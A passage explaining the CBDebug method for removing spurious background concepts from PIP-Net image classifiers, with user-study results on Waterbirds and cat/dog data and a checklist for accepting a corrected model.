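The *labeling* step runs the training photographs through the original model and records each photograph's scores for the unwanted concepts. A photograph with high scores for two bamboo prototypes probably has bamboo in the background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

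The *reweighting* step tries to break the link between these scores and the class. The program makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random, so the concepts no longer predict the class. It then trains a small classifier to tell whether a combination of label and scores comes from the original or the shuffled data. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that the combination for photograph $i$ comes from the shuffled data, the photograph's weight is

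$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

Photographs of waterbirds on land are rare in the original data but common after shuffling, so they receive high weights. If the classifier estimates a probability of 0.9, for example, the weight is 9.

The published weights for one user suggest that this step only partly removes the correlation in Waterbirds. The table compares those weights with ones calculated from the group sizes that would make class and background independent.

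| Group | Training photographs | Weight for independence | Average weight from CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before reweighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. With CBDebug's weights, the figures are effectively 88% and 39%. The background is much less informative but still predicts the class, perhaps partly because the scores for the unwanted concepts do not identify every background correctly.

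The *augmentation* step alters photographs that fit the bias. For PIP-Net, the program pastes small patches of unwanted concepts into them without changing their labels. A waterbird on water might receive patches of bamboo, so bamboo would no longer be a reliable sign of a landbird. The probability of altering photograph $i$ is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

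where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest weights and $\gamma$ is usually 2. If the weights range from 0.5 to 8, a waterbird on water with a weight of 0.6 has a 97% chance of being altered. For a waterbird on land with a weight of 7.1, the chance is about 1%. The program then retrains the model on the weighted and altered photographs.

### Results from six debugging sessions

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. Two students worked on each of three trained PIP-Nets, and on Waterbirds their choices agreed 97.9% of the time. The task was easier than an open search because the instructions explained spurious correlations and gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow.

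The table shows PIP-Net's results on Waterbirds, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Removal | 92.6% | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5% | 71.6% ± 1.9 |
| Reweighting only | 93.2% | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
| Augmentation only | 92.4% | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
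| CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy by 7.5 percentage points and average accuracy by 1.4. The two steps seem to work better together than separately. The control, ordinary retraining, shows that extra training alone did not produce the improvement.

ProtoPDebug did no better than the original model. This may be partly because each student gave feedback only once, whereas Bontempelli and colleagues repeat the inspection until no spurious prototypes remain. They also designed the method for ProtoPNet, whose prototypes belong to individual classes.

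The results varied considerably between sessions. If the six sessions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for CBDebug's average would be about 75% to 84%. The true uncertainty is probably greater because each pair of students worked on the same trained model. CBDebug is likely better than removal in this experiment, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

Learning from Failure, a method that needs no user feedback, reached 75.4%. It uses how training progresses to identify photographs that contradict a spurious cue. The students' feedback may therefore explain only part of CBDebug's improvement.

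Enouen and Galhotra also compared the six prototypes that responded most strongly before and after CBDebug. Two of the original model's top six showed bamboo. After retraining, prototypes that showed parts of birds had replaced them in the top six. PIP-Net used well over a hundred prototypes on this task, so six good patches are weak evidence about the rest.

The accuracies suggest that some of the bias remained. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 20.4 points to 14.3, but the model still misclassified about one in five photographs in the worst group. Methods that use background labels reach 87 to 93% worst-group accuracy, though with a different type of network.

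The improvement was smaller on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, where the spurious cue was whether the animal was indoors or outdoors. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.3%. The students agreed less often about which prototypes to remove, and the patches were less distinct. The backgrounds in the foliage case come from the original photographs, so it is more like this case than like Waterbirds.

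CBDebug also assumes that an unwanted concept is irrelevant to the whole task. To remove foliage only from the choice between catbirds and terns, a developer would have to adapt the method, for instance by changing the weights for just those two species. In the invented counts used earlier, only two terns had foliage behind them, and each would need a weight of 5.75 to make foliage independent of species. A large network could memorize those two photographs. New photographs of terns among leaves and catbirds over water would be more useful because they would show the model different birds in these settings.

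Sometimes it is better to remove images from the dataset. In a set of ankle X-rays, Nauta and colleagues found a prototype for casts and splints that counted as evidence of a fracture. The X-rays showing casts and splints came from follow-up visits and should not have been included. The prototype can help find them, but someone should check each match before deleting it, because the prototype also matched a few images of soft tissue.

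### Acceptance checks for a corrected model

A developer should set the standards for accepting a corrected model before seeing its results. The test photographs must not include any that the developer used to find or correct the bias.

1. **Repeat the background edits.** Put test catbirds over water and onto different foliage. The difference in their match scores and predictions should be close to zero. Do the same with terns.
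2. **Measure each group again.** Collect enough catbirds without foliage to get a useful estimate. If the model correctly classifies 88 of 100, its true accuracy is probably between 80% and 93%. Accuracy on catbirds with foliage should not fall much, since a model can also close the gap by getting worse on the easier group.
3. **Count abstentions separately.** A model that abstains on half of the catbirds over water makes fewer mistakes but is not much help with those birds.
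4. **Check the other species.** Retraining changes the whole network, and a new prototype for separating catbirds from terns may cause mistakes elsewhere.
5. **Inspect every prototype again.** Look for new background cues and for prototypes whose weights have increased. Use saliency maps and edited photographs for doubtful cases.
6. **Compare the result with simpler corrections.** Retrain one copy of the model for the same time without feedback, and delete an equal number of randomly chosen prototypes from another. The correction should do clearly better than both.
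7. **Repeat the whole correction.** Use several training runs and at least two people, and report the worst result along with the average. If one run in five still relies on foliage, the developer has to test the particular model that people will use, whatever the average was.
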